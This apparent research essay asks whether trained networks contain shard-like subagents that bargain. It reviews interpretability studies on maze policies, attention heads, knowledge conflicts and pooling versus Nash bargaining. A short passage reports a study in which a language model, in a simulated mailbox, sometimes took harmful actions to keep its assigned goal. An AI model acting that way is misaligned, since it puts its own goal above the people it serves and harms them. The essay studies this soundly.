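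Those two pathways are separable, and both raise the logit of "her". Decomposition recovered a lot of structure here, but that structure may be far from a pair of negotiators, because neither pathway has anything to lose if the model writes "his". The model had also learned only to predict text and had never received a reward, so by shard theory's definition it had no shards.

Most of the subcomponents in the attention layers spread over several heads, and some took part in more than one function. A transformer selects which earlier words to draw on by matching a "query" from the current word against a "key" from each earlier word. In layer one, Braun and colleagues found a query subcomponent that the model needs on 96.7 percent of words. It works with one key subcomponent to direct attention to the previous word, and with another, which responds to punctuation, to direct attention to the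 last break in the sentence. If these two functions were rival parties, both would include the query subcomponent.

The decomposition is also only approximate. When Braun and colleagues ran the model with only the pieces they classed as needed, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training. It held up fairly well against a 20-step search for damaging combinations but broke down completely against a 160-step search. (They argue that perfect robustness wouldn't be desirable anyway.) In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant said the method would struggle to separate circuits in one layer that are all in use on every word of every text. It could still separate two shards that are active together in the pass where they supposedly bargain, as long as each is also active without the other on other inputs.

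### Shards as recurring weight changes

VPD finds pieces by their present function, but a shard must also be a product of past reinforcement. Drori's *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes using that history to find shards. Each change that a reward makes to the weights is a long list of numbers. Drori suggests collecting these lists and training a sparse autoencoder on them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each item in a collection by adding up a few entries from a dictionary. Each dictionary entry would then be a shard, a direction in which similar rewards have repeatedly pushed the weights.

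The toy network shows what such an entry could look like. With both juice and adult in view, a reward for reaching raises the juice weight by 0.29, as before. The same rule also lowers the adult weight by about 0.24, because a weaker adult signal makes reaching more likely. If the baby turns to the adult instead and gets a reward of 1, the juice weight falls by 0.71 and the adult weight rises by 0.76. An autoencoder might well separate these changes into a juice shard and an adult shard, but the shards would be nearly opposite changes to the same two weights, not separate regions of the network.

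Drori presents this as an idea for someone to try, and names three obstacles. Each list of changes has a number for every weight in the network, so storing enough lists takes a great deal of memory. The autoencoder could become too large to train. There also might be no small set of entries that can rebuild the changes. There is some reason for optimism on the last point, since Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a language model's weights. If the proposal worked, it would show which computations share a history of reward, but not whether any of them ranks outcomes.

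### Two goals in a maze

The main early evidence that a trained policy contains something like shards comes from the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes. At each step it receives a small picture of the maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions and for staying put. It has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. It has no memory, so each move comes from a single forward pass.

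During training, the simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching the cheese, which was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right anyway. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which these two routes split at what they called the decision square. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would.

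One of the three was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which helped with prediction even after they controlled for the number of steps along the path. The mouse can't walk through walls, so a part that compared how long each route would take should respond to the number of steps. The network seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks.

They then searched for the source of this response inside the network. About halfway through, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Eleven of the channels had high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behavior, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' values with those from a second maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 percent of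 the time when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and 11 percent of the time when it was in the same place.

The network has 32,768 activations at that point. When the researchers set just one activation in one of these channels to a high value, the mouse tended to head for the matching part of the maze. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the network then gave the steps along the direct route to the target an average probability of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised this only to 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

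Another experiment altered the two tendencies separately. Mini and colleagues took the difference between the activations with the cheese present and with it absent, and subtracted this "cheese vector" during later passes. In 100 mazes, the mouse became much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there. Doing both at once produced both effects, and the researchers were surprised that the two did not interfere with each other. (Adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector had no such effect.)

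These results are good evidence that one action can depend on separable influences whose strength varies with the situation, but much weaker evidence that any part of the network evaluates outcomes. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, as expected if the channels only record where the cheese is. Changing the address in a taxi driver's phone would also redirect the taxi, although the phone has no preference about where the taxi goes.

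A shard theorist can reply that motivation has to be made of something, and that at a low enough level its ingredients will always look like records and multiplications. That is fair, but it applies to the whole circuit that takes the mouse to the cheese, and most of that circuit may not be specific to cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* identified channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network that indicate whether to go up, down, left or right. These channels led to the cheese when it was in its usual region but often led to the top right when the cheese was elsewhere, so at that depth the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the top right use the same machinery.

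### Rankings in agents and language models

A later study, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, found even less separation. Its network had to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, at a different level for each, and their activity over time was almost the same from one target to another (average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two layers). In a maze without locks, where any order would do, the agent still went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time. When the researcher added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, the agent went to the green key 94 percent of the time and still found its way through the maze.

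This fits poorly with the idea that each goal has its own subnetwork. If the level of activity in shared channels determines which goal the agent pursues, the goals are more like settings of one mechanism than separate subnetworks. The study covers one small network in one game, and the researcher warns that the added offset takes the network outside its normal range. Still, it suggests that the separate cheese channels may have been specific to a simple task with one target.

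Whole agents can have surprisingly orderly preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, some with a second stage of training on a different object. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs that 24 objects allow. Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. The researchers gave every object a score $s$ and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

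$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If an agent usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could fit those choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after training on the second goal, even when the second goal lacked them.

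Shard theory would predict that an old preference survives alongside a newer one, but the ranking here belongs to the whole agent. The variables that Brown and Young use to predict it summarize behavior, and they could fit equally well whether the two preferences occupy separate subnetworks or the same weights. To show that a part has a ranking, someone would have to isolate that part's contribution to the choices and find a stable set of scores that fits it, preferably one that differs from the scores of the rest of the network.

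Researchers have found parts of language models that are linked to particular values. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose activations distinguish answers that have a quality, such as honesty or harmlessness, from answers that lack it. They tested six qualities. For honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and coherence in one model, fewer than 3 percent of heads did this with more than 80 percent accuracy. They also suppressed the top 15 percent of heads for each quality. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of answers that another language model judged honest fell from 0.61 to 0.14. Suppressing the same number of random heads lowered it to 0.41.

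Suppressing the random heads also did substantial damage, which is a reason for caution. On one of two harmlessness tests in a smaller Llama model, it did more damage than suppressing the selected heads. The sets of heads for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty also overlap so much that suppressing any one set impairs the other two qualities. Directions in the residual stream can overlap too. *Value Entanglement* (2026) extracted separate directions for moral, grammatical and economic value, and reports that some models conflate these kinds of good.

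The heads were selected for responding differently to good and bad answers that were already written. A smoke detector responds differently to smoke and clean air, but it doesn't rank possible outcomes. Similarly, a part could detect dishonesty very reliably and have no representation of what would happen if the model said one thing instead of another.

### Players that choose nothing

Control is the easiest of the three requirements to establish, because researchers can remove a part and see what changes. The Shapley value, developed in cooperative game theory to divide the proceeds of a joint venture, extends this to parts whose effects depend on each other. It gives each player, here a part of the network, the average of what that player adds to the result over every order in which the players could join.

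In the toy network, the players are the juice unit and the adult unit, and the result is the probability of reaching. With neither unit the probability is 0.33. With only the juice unit it is 0.87, with only the adult unit 0.15, and with both 0.67. The juice unit adds 0.53 if it joins first and 0.51 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is about 0.52. The adult unit's is about −0.19. Together, the two values account for the rise from 0.33 to 0.67.

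Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, apply this to real networks by disabling units in many combinations, in models as large as the language model Mixtral-8x7B. In Mixtral, they found groups of weights that specialize in particular languages. Units are called players and groups of them coalitions, but the researchers choose which units to disable, and no unit decides whether to join a coalition. The same mathematics would apply to the ingredients of a cake, so a part can have a large and precisely measured share of control without having any goals for that control to serve.

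### Two standards for having a ranking

How many parties a network contains depends heavily on what counts as having a ranking. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use a very permissive standard. They count any probability distribution over outcomes as an agent, provided that it gives every outcome some chance. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it ranks more likely outcomes higher. Lee and colleagues give two reasons for defining utility this way. The first is a theory called active inference, in which an agent's goals are predictions that it acts to fulfill. The second is that most language models learn by maximizing the log-probability of text, which Lee and colleagues take to be the quantity that training makes a network pursue.

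The definition is useful for their purpose, which is to prove when a combination of such agents can leave every member better off. As a way to find parties inside a network, it finds too many. If someone writes the network's logits as a weighted sum of other lists of logits, each of those lists gives a probability distribution and therefore an agent. The toy network's logits for reaching, turning and staying still are 2, 1 and 0, and one way to write them is

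$$(2,\,1,\,0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(4,\,2,\,-4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0,\,0,\,4)$$

The second list on the right gives staying still a probability of about 96 percent. By this standard, the network contains an agent that strongly prefers to stay still, although no unit in it promotes staying still. The same three numbers can be split in infinitely many other ways, each with its own set of agents. The standard gives every list a ranking, but it can't show which lists correspond to parts of the network.

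A stricter standard requires behavior that adjusts to reach an outcome. If a part's goal is juice and the way to get juice changes, the part's contribution should change so that the baby still gets juice. A part can meet this standard without trying several things in one pass, as long as it would have pushed for a different action if that action had led to the juice. The toy model's juice unit fails because it adds to the score for reaching whenever juice is in view, even if reaching would knock the pouch off the table.

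Some networks do contain mechanisms that adjust in this way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Its channels hold plans for where each box will go. The network extends these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the squares. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can take over. This looks a lot like evaluating outcomes, but the network is recurrent, which means it feeds its activations back into itself and runs again. All its plans also serve the same goal of getting the boxes onto their squares.

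The maze network as a whole probably meets the stricter standard too, at least roughly, since it reaches the cheese in mazes it was not trained on. The 11 cheese channels do not seem to be the part that adjusts to new walls. When Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' values with those from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place, the most likely action usually stayed the same. The channels must therefore carry much the same information whatever the walls are, and other parts of the network must compute the route.

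A cheese party that met the stricter standard would have to include those other parts, and judging by the signpost channels, a corner party would probably need many of the same ones. Two parties can share parts and still be separate, just as two people who own a car together can bargain over where to go in it. But each of those people has preferences that don't depend on the car. Without the shared parts, the cheese side of the maze network is mainly a record of where the cheese is, and no one has found a ranking in it.

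## Agreement or a weighted sum

If a network contained two parties with conflicting rankings, the forward pass would still have to produce one set of probabilities. A bargain and a weighted sum can both produce a compromise, so seeing where they differ takes some arithmetic.

### How a network combines scores

Most networks that choose among options end with an addition and a softmax. Each part that writes to the residual stream raises or lowers the logit of every option, and these contributions add up. If party 1 contributes $z_1(a)$ to the logit of option $a$ and party 2 contributes $z_2(a)$, then

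$$p(a) \;\propto\; e^{z_1(a)+z_2(a)} = e^{z_1(a)} \times e^{z_2(a)}$$

On its own, party 1 would give the option a probability $P_1(a)$ proportional to $e^{z_1(a)}$, and the same goes for party 2. Adding scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. The general form of this rule is logarithmic pooling:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_1(a)^{\beta_1}\, P_2(a)^{\beta_2}$$

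The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ usually sum to 1, and $Z$ does the rescaling.

For example, the baby could go to the juice (A), go to the adult (B), or carry the juice to the adult (C). The juice side of the network alone would give these plans the probabilities (0.60, 0.05, 0.35), and the adult side alone would give them (0.05, 0.60, 0.35). With equal weights, each plan's score is the square root of the product of its two probabilities, which is about 0.173 for A and B and 0.35 for C. Dividing each score by the total gives probabilities of about (0.25, 0.25, 0.50).

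So C wins, although neither side ranks it first. Multiplication penalizes any plan to which one side gives a very low probability. Linear pooling, which simply averages the two distributions, gives (0.325, 0.325, 0.35), and C is barely ahead. (A network that adds the two sides' scores at full strength, with both weights equal to 1, gives about (0.16, 0.16, 0.67). The order is the same but the preference is sharper.)

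The same thing happens in trained networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer whose logits are the sum of three contributions. One comes directly from the current piece of text and its position, one from attention, and one from the MLP, the block of ordinary units that follows attention. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the network correctly predicts "E", even though none of the three contributions is highest for "E". The direct contribution is highest for "Mrs", the one from attention for a lower-case "ely", and the one from the MLP for "ATION". "E" has the highest total because all three contributions to it are fairly high.

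The largest direct weight from "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. It probably exists because the network has to fit a huge number of connections through a residual stream of only 256 numbers. Other contributions outweigh it, so it does little harm, and training put little pressure on the network to remove it. Since a part's highest-scoring option can be noise of this kind, it would be a mistake to describe the three parts here as parties that settled for less than they wanted.

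### The same compromise from a bargain

Bargaining over the same plans also selects C if we treat the probabilities as payoffs and each side gets 0 without an agreement. Going to the juice is then worth 0.60 to the juice side and 0.05 to the adult side. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which is 0.03 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.1225 for C.

When both disagreement payoffs are zero, the product of the gains is the product of the probabilities, and equal pooling ranks the plans by the square root of that product. On these assumptions, bargaining and pooling always pick the same plan, so even a reasonable-looking compromise is not evidence of a bargain.

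The procedures give different results when one side's alternative to agreement improves. Suppose a parent will probably bring some juice soon if the baby does nothing. This raises the juice side's disagreement payoff to 0.32, while the adult side's stays at 0.

| Plan | Product of gains, both disagreement payoffs 0 | Product of gains, juice side's disagreement payoff 0.32 | Probability under equal pooling |
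|---|---|---|---|
| A: go to the juice | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 | 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.014 | 0.25 |
| B: go to the adult | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 | worse for the juice side than no deal | 0.25 |
| C: carry the juice over | 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 | 0.03 × 0.35 = 0.0105 | 0.50 |

Among these three plans, the Nash choice moves from C to A, because the juice side now gains almost nothing from C, while A still gives the adult side a little more than nothing. The switch happens when the juice side's disagreement payoff passes about 0.308. The pooled choice stays at C because the pooling formula doesn't include disagreement payoffs.

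The change is more gradual if the sides can agree on a lottery between plans, as Nash allowed. The best lottery gives A some probability once the juice side's disagreement payoff is above about 0.06, and about 52 percent when that payoff is 0.32. Since a policy outputs probabilities, an experimenter should look for a rise in A's probability and not only for a change in the most likely action.

Researchers could test for bargaining by holding fixed how much each side values each plan, changing only what one side would get without a deal, and checking whether the choice moves in that side's favor. If it does not, the network is not bargaining in Nash's sense over those plans.

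The test is much better at ruling out bargaining than at establishing it, because addition can also produce a positive result. Suppose the juice side adds the logarithm of its gain over 0.32 to the logits, instead of the logarithm of its payoff. The sum of the two sides' contributions is then the logarithm of the product of the gains, and the softmax favors A over C. The network has done the arbitrator's calculation in two halves, neither of which could refuse anything.

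### When pooling benefits every member

All these figures depend on taking probabilities as payoffs. Lee and colleagues take log-probabilities as utilities instead, and ask when a pool can leave all its members better off. Their measure is the welfare gap. It compares an agent's expected utility under the pooled distribution $P$ with its expected utility under its own distribution $P_i$:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) \;-\; \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o)$$

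In the baby's case, each side's expected utility falls from about −0.82 under its own distribution to about −1.40 under the pool, a gap of about −0.58. By this measure, the compromise makes both sides worse off.

With only two possible outcomes, some member always loses. Lee and colleagues prove that no positive weights can benefit one of two different agents without harming the other. Suppose the baby can only choose A or B, and the juice side gives A a higher probability than the adult side does. The pooled probability of A lies between theirs, so pooling makes A less likely than under the juice side's own distribution and more likely than under the adult side's. The juice side avoids a loss only if it gives A a probability of at most half, and the adult side only if it gives A at least half. Both cannot be true, because the adult side's probability for A is the lower one.

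Linear pooling fails for any number of outcomes, because averaging the distributions is the same as picking one agent at random and letting it decide alone. An agent with very different preferences loses a lot when another is picked. In the baby's case, both gaps under linear pooling are about −0.68.

With three or more outcomes and logarithmic pooling, everyone can gain. Suppose the juice side's distribution is (0.299, 0.001, 0.700) and the adult side's is (0.001, 0.299, 0.700). Equal pooling gives C a probability of about 0.95, and both gaps are about +0.09. Each side already preferred C and nearly ruled out the other's second choice, so pooling shifts probability from the plans they disagreed about to the one they shared. Other groups of agents are incompatible, meaning that no positive weights leave them all better off. An agent that is itself a pool of smaller agents can also gain from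 joining a larger pool while one of those smaller agents loses.

These theorems are about composition and don't establish when parts of a network would agree to cooperate. They compare each agent's outcome with its own distribution, which is what would happen if it were in sole control. Whether it would agree depends on the disagreement point, which is what happens if nobody makes a deal. Ana does well to get 60 from the concert when her alternative pays 30, but almost any deal would count as a loss for her if it were compared with dividing the fee as she liked. A negative welfare gap therefore does not show that a party would refuse.

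A positive gap doesn't require a second party either. If the juice side's logits double, its distribution becomes about (0.74, 0.01, 0.25), and its expected utility, still measured by its original distribution, rises from −0.82 to −0.66. Lee and colleagues say their results do not require the members of a pool to be identifiable circuits in a trained model. The theorems set limits on what pooling can do for its members, but they don't explain how a network ends up with one pool rather than another.

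### A gate that needs two inputs

So far the two sides have only added scores. One objection is that even if the final step is a sum, the layers before it contain nonlinear units, so what one part contributes can depend on what another part is doing. How much information attention moves between words also depends on the text. A part might therefore have a real veto before the logits are computed.

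A single unit is enough to show how. Let it receive two inputs, each 0 or 1, and compute

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

The output $y$ is 0.5 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the logits for going to the juice and going to the adult are both 2, and the logit for carrying the juice to the adult is $10y$. If both inputs are 1, that logit is 5 and carrying the juice has a probability of about 0.91. If either input is 0, the logit is 0 and the probability falls to about 0.06.

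A plain sum cannot do this, because switching off $x_1$ would lower the logit by the same amount whatever $x_2$ is. Here it lowers the logit by 5 if $x_2$ is on and has no effect if $x_2$ is off.

The gate is the simplest form of agreement dependence. The juice is carried over only with both inputs, and otherwise something else happens. But no offer passes between the inputs, and they may not represent acceptance at all. A vault that opens only when two keys turn together still needs both keys if a timer turns them every morning, though nobody has agreed to anything. Similarly, $x_1$ might only indicate that juice is in view.

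$x_1$ counts as acceptance only if it depends on whether the plan is better for the juice side than no deal. A network could compute this. The plan is worth 0.35 to the juice side, so $x_1$ would be on if that side's disagreement payoff were 0.32 and off if it were 0.40. The network would compute a separate comparison for the adult side. Both comparisons and the gate fit in a few successive layers, without feedback. One forward pass is therefore enough for agreement dependence, provided that the two sides exist and the network represents what each would get without a deal.

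The terms would still be fixed in advance, because a gate for plan C can only pass or block C. If the juice side's alternative improved enough for that side to reject C, the network would need another gate to test whether both sides accept A. Training could build a gate for every plan and a rule for choosing among the plans that pass. The network would then act like an arbitrator who needs both sides' consent. This is more than a weighted sum because either side can reject a plan, but neither side proposes one.

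### What no deal could be

When Ana and Ben fail to agree, the concert does not take place. But a policy always produces an output, because every forward pass ends with probabilities that sum to 1. Any no-deal outcome must therefore be one of the network's ordinary outputs, or some pattern in them.

The most natural candidate for a disagreement outcome is a default action, which for the baby could be staying still. To qualify, the action has to result from one side's refusal, even when the other side strongly favors another action. It is not enough that it happens when nothing else scores well. The toy network does not meet this condition. Removing the adult unit mainly makes the baby reach for the juice more often, and staying still remains unlikely.

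Another possibility is indecision, where two sides cancel out, the options end up with similar scores, and the random draw decides. In the three-plan example, a coin toss between A and B would be worth 0.325 to each side, slightly less than the 0.35 each gets from C, so both would have a reason to accept C if refusing it led to the coin toss. Usually, though, nearly equal scores only mean that two contributions happened to be about equally strong.

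A language model can also give an answer that serves neither side. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied cases in which a model must either do something harmful to keep a goal or refuse and lose it. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In one version, the model worked through a simulated mailbox and had to find the relevant facts for itself. It ended with the harmful action in only 2.8 percent of 1,880 runs, and in 84 percent it neither took that action nor refused.

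That rate probably overstates how often negotiation failed. When the messages were already open and the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to keep the goal, the harmful share was 45.3 percent, which suggests that many of the unresolved runs never reached the conflict. Each run also took many forward passes, so the result is weak evidence about what happens within one.

The disagreement outcome is the output the network produces when its parts fail to agree, so an experimenter can only find it by making one part refuse. Outputs that look like deadlock may have other causes.

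### Facts against prompts

Researchers have measured several kinds of conflict within single passes. The best-known early case sets a fact against a false statement in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave language models a sentence saying that Google developed the iPhone, then repeated it up to the company's name. One mechanism copies "Google" from the prompt, while another retrieves "Apple" from what the model learned in training. They used about 10,000 such prompts, mainly with GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), and repeated the work with the much larger Pythia-6.9B.

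GPT-2 gave the copied word a higher logit than the factual word 96 percent of the time. Both logits rose through the layers, and a gap opened between them after about the fifth of twelve layers. Two attention heads supplied about 70 percent of the total contribution favoring the factual word, by lowering the copied word's logit. Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the copied word by five, which changed two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values. The factual word then had the higher logit 50 percent of the time, up from 4 percent. When they removed the two heads instead, that rate fell from 4.13 percent to 0.65 percent.

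These results fit a sum of contributions, in which strengthening one side makes it win more often and removing it helps its rival. If the recall side had held a veto over the copied word, and its absence had counted as a veto, removing it should have weakened the copied word. Ortu and colleagues describe mechanisms as competing, and Ma and colleagues say that values may "compete with or reinforce one another" inside a model. Adding positive and negative numbers is enough to produce both competition and reinforcement.

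The result has held up, with qualifications. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and found that GPT-2 got only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts in its prompts right without the false statement, though it was supposed to get them all right. After they filtered the data, the main findings still held for the two original models. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the heads were much less specialized, and similar interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15 to 22 percent.

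The intervention's effect also depended on the prompt's topic. More than half of GPT-2's prompts were about vehicles or computers, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Outside three such categories, the model usually still gave the copied word after the intervention. Rewording the unfinished sentence as a question raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 gave the fact from 5 percent to just under half, about as much as the intervention did. This fits the idea that copying is stronger when the model can repeat a sentence verbatim.

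When Dotsinski and colleagues combined the question with the intervention, GPT-2 gave neither the fact nor the copied word on more than 1,300 of 4,329 prompts. They had selected prompts on which it originally gave one or the other, so these answers were new. The intervention may have lowered the copied word's score without raising the fact's, leaving some other word ahead of both. That explanation is simpler than reading these answers as the no-deal outcome.

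Later studies make it harder to say which parts belong to which side. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) attributes these conflicts to "memory heads" and "context heads", whose inconsistent information merges in the later layers. Pruning increased the model's use of memory by 44.0 percent or its use of context by 38.5 percent, depending on which heads were removed. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) finds the conflicts in superposition, meaning that the same components contribute to both sides. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) describes earlier work reporting that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Pruning can change the outcome in such a network, but it doesn't show that the heads belong to two lasting parties.

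The strength of a memory also has a graded effect on whether a model follows a prompt that contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that the odds of following the prompt fall by 31 to 40 percent for each unit of log-popularity, a measure of how well known the fact is. A Llama model followed the prompt 84.6 percent of the time for the facts it held least firmly and 53.8 percent for those it held most firmly. A softmax over added scores produces such a slope, but the regression behind the 31 to 40 percent figure assumes it by modeling the log-odds as a straight line. A better-known fact is also a stronger contribution rather than a better fallback if no agreement is reached.

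### Values against values

Conflicts between values are closer to what shard theorists have in mind. Before their work on mailboxes, Jaipersaud and Creager tested directly whether such conflicts resolve by addition. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, and had the model answer each with a single token meaning either harm or refusal. The difference between the two tokens' logits measures which way and how far the model leans after one pass.

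They also needed to know how important each goal was to the model, and how severe it took each harm to be. For this they asked separate questions that compared two goals or two harms and never a goal with a harm. Scores fitted to these answers put goals on one scale and harms on another. The simplest prediction for goal $i$ and harm $j$ is then

$$D_{ij} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j$$

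where $D_{ij}$ is the logit difference in favor of harm, $G_i$ is the goal's importance and $H_j$ is the harm's severity.

With three fitted numbers, this formula explained 55.8 percent of the variation in held-out conflicts. Importance alone explained 23.4 percent and severity alone 30.2 percent. If some harms were so severe that no goal could outweigh them, the effect of importance should depend on severity, but adding a term for that raised the formula's figure only to 59.2 percent. Giving each goal and each harm its own effect, still without any interaction, raised it to 81.0 percent, and adding a more flexible interaction raised it to 88.8 percent. Most of the variation is therefore additive, but some depends on how goals and harms interact.

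Putting the same choice inside a fictional scenario worked similarly. Across the 94 conflicts tested this way, the new logit difference was roughly 1.10 times the old one minus 7.53, so the scenario mainly added a constant shift toward refusal.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for the same structure in a model's activations. They wrote requests that put two values in tension. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against harmlessness. Another language model judged how well each response preserved the two values. From these judgments, Che and Wu found a single direction in the activations that many conflicts share, and gave each of ten values a number along it. The difference between two values' numbers gives a prediction for a conflict between them, even if the fitting used no examples of that pair.

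The average score of these predictions over such pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They worked best when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, and less well for conflicts between protective values such as honesty and privacy. Pushing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B along the predicted directions shifted the trade-off as intended in all eight pairs tested. The average swing was 42.8 points on the judge's scale of −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

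When Che and Wu also used examples of the pair in question, they could predict much of the outcome before the model had written a word. A linear readout of the activations at the last token of the prompt scored 0.79 to 0.88, while a classifier that saw only the text scored 0.68 to 0.70. This is evidence against the idea that conflicts between values usually take a long exchange to settle. It also suggests that, for the requests they studied, two conflicting values often correspond to opposite movements along one direction. However, a linear readout can only find this kind of structure, and more complicated processes could account for its errors.

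Evidence of addition does not by itself rule out a bargain, because the logarithm of the Nash product is also a sum, with one term for each party. Jaipersaud and Creager's forced choice has no separate outcome for disagreement, because it permits only two answers and every failure to accept one counts as choosing the other. To distinguish bargaining from a weighted sum, an experiment has to change what a party would get without a deal, and none of these studies did.

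### Changing the alternative

Adding a fourth action, waiting, would turn the baby's three plans into such an experiment. Suppose a light in the room shows how likely juice is to arrive if the baby waits. The adult never comes over to a baby that waits, so waiting is worth nothing to the adult side. Training would include many settings of the light so that the network could learn what waiting is worth to the juice side.

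The experimenter first changes only the light. In a simple weighted sum, the light affects only the score for waiting. The ratio between the probabilities of C and A stays the same, because a softmax makes that ratio depend only on the difference between their logits. In the equal pool, C is about twice as likely as A at every setting. If the choice follows the Nash product, A gains on C as the light gets brighter and overtakes it when waiting is worth about 0.308 to the juice side.

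If the ratio changes, the network could still have learned a rule about the light, as a wasp might forage less when other nests are nearby. The next test therefore intervenes inside the network. The experimenter runs a pass with the light off, which makes C the leading plan. Late in the pass, they overwrite the activation that the juice side uses as the value of waiting. They set it to 0.40 and leave everything that other parts have already computed unchanged.

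The explanations now predict different actions. C is worth only 0.35 to the juice side, less than waiting is, but A is still better for both sides than waiting. If the network uses fixed weights, it still picks C, because the adult side scores waiting very low. If the network maximizes the product of the gains, using the new figure, it switches to A. If C needs the juice side's acceptance and it is too late in the pass to consider another plan, the baby waits, even though A would have been better for both sides.

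Waiting would be persuasive evidence only if it began when the figure passed 0.35, the value of C to the juice side, and if a matching change on the adult side had the same effect. Equally large changes to unrelated activations should not cause waiting, since any disruption might push the network toward a default action, much as GPT-2 produced words that belonged to neither side. The experiment also needs a network in which someone has already located the two sides and the figure for waiting. A small network with a hand-built gate would be a sensible place to check that the method can detect agreement dependence where it is known to exist.

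## A model of the other party

A gate can make a plan depend on two sides' acceptance even if neither side has any information about the other. Bargaining also requires at least one side to predict how the other would respond to different offers. Parts of a trained network respond to one another, sometimes very precisely, but they can do so without predicting anything about each other.

### Habit, reading and prediction

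Ana could come to ask for 60 in several ways. She might always ask for 60 because it has usually worked with Ben. She might wait until Ben has asked for 40 and then take the rest. Or she might work out that Ben would refuse 30 but accept 40, and ask for 60 before he has said anything.

Parts of a network can be sensitive to each other in the same three ways:

- Training has fitted a part's weights to what the other part usually outputs.
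- A part reads what the other has actually output in this pass, and responds to it.
- A part represents what the other would do if it received a different message, and this affects the message it sends.

The differences show when Ben's solo fee rises, say to 45. If Ana goes by habit, she still asks for 60 and loses the concert. If she waits for him to speak, he asks for 50 and she takes the other 50. If she can predict his response and has heard about the new fee, she lowers her demand before he speaks.

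The toy network contains both of the simpler kinds of sensitivity. Training adjusted the adult unit's weight while the juice unit was also affecting the probabilities, so the weight of 1.5 partly reflects what the juice unit usually does. But if an experimenter sets the juice unit's output to 0 during a pass, the adult unit still adds 1.5. The unit in layer two responds to the juice signal during the pass, subtracting 0.5 from the score for turning when the signal is 2, and would subtract 1.5 if the signal were 3. Neither unit represents what would happen if the network had sent a different signal.

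Only a part that represents such alternatives has a model of the other party, but the model can be very small. A single activation that encodes the lowest share Ben would accept is enough to predict his response to any offer. If its value is 35, Ana asks for 65. If an experimenter changes it to 45, she asks for 55, even though Ben's actual minimum hasn't changed. A network could compute an estimate like this in one layer and use it in the next.

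### Are fitted weights a compressed model?

This may draw the line in the wrong place. Over thousands of negotiations with Ben, Ana may have formed a habit of asking for 60 on weekdays and 50 on weekends, when he has better alternatives. That habit contains a lot of information about Ben and could be called a compressed model of him. Every model in a network is also stored in its weights.

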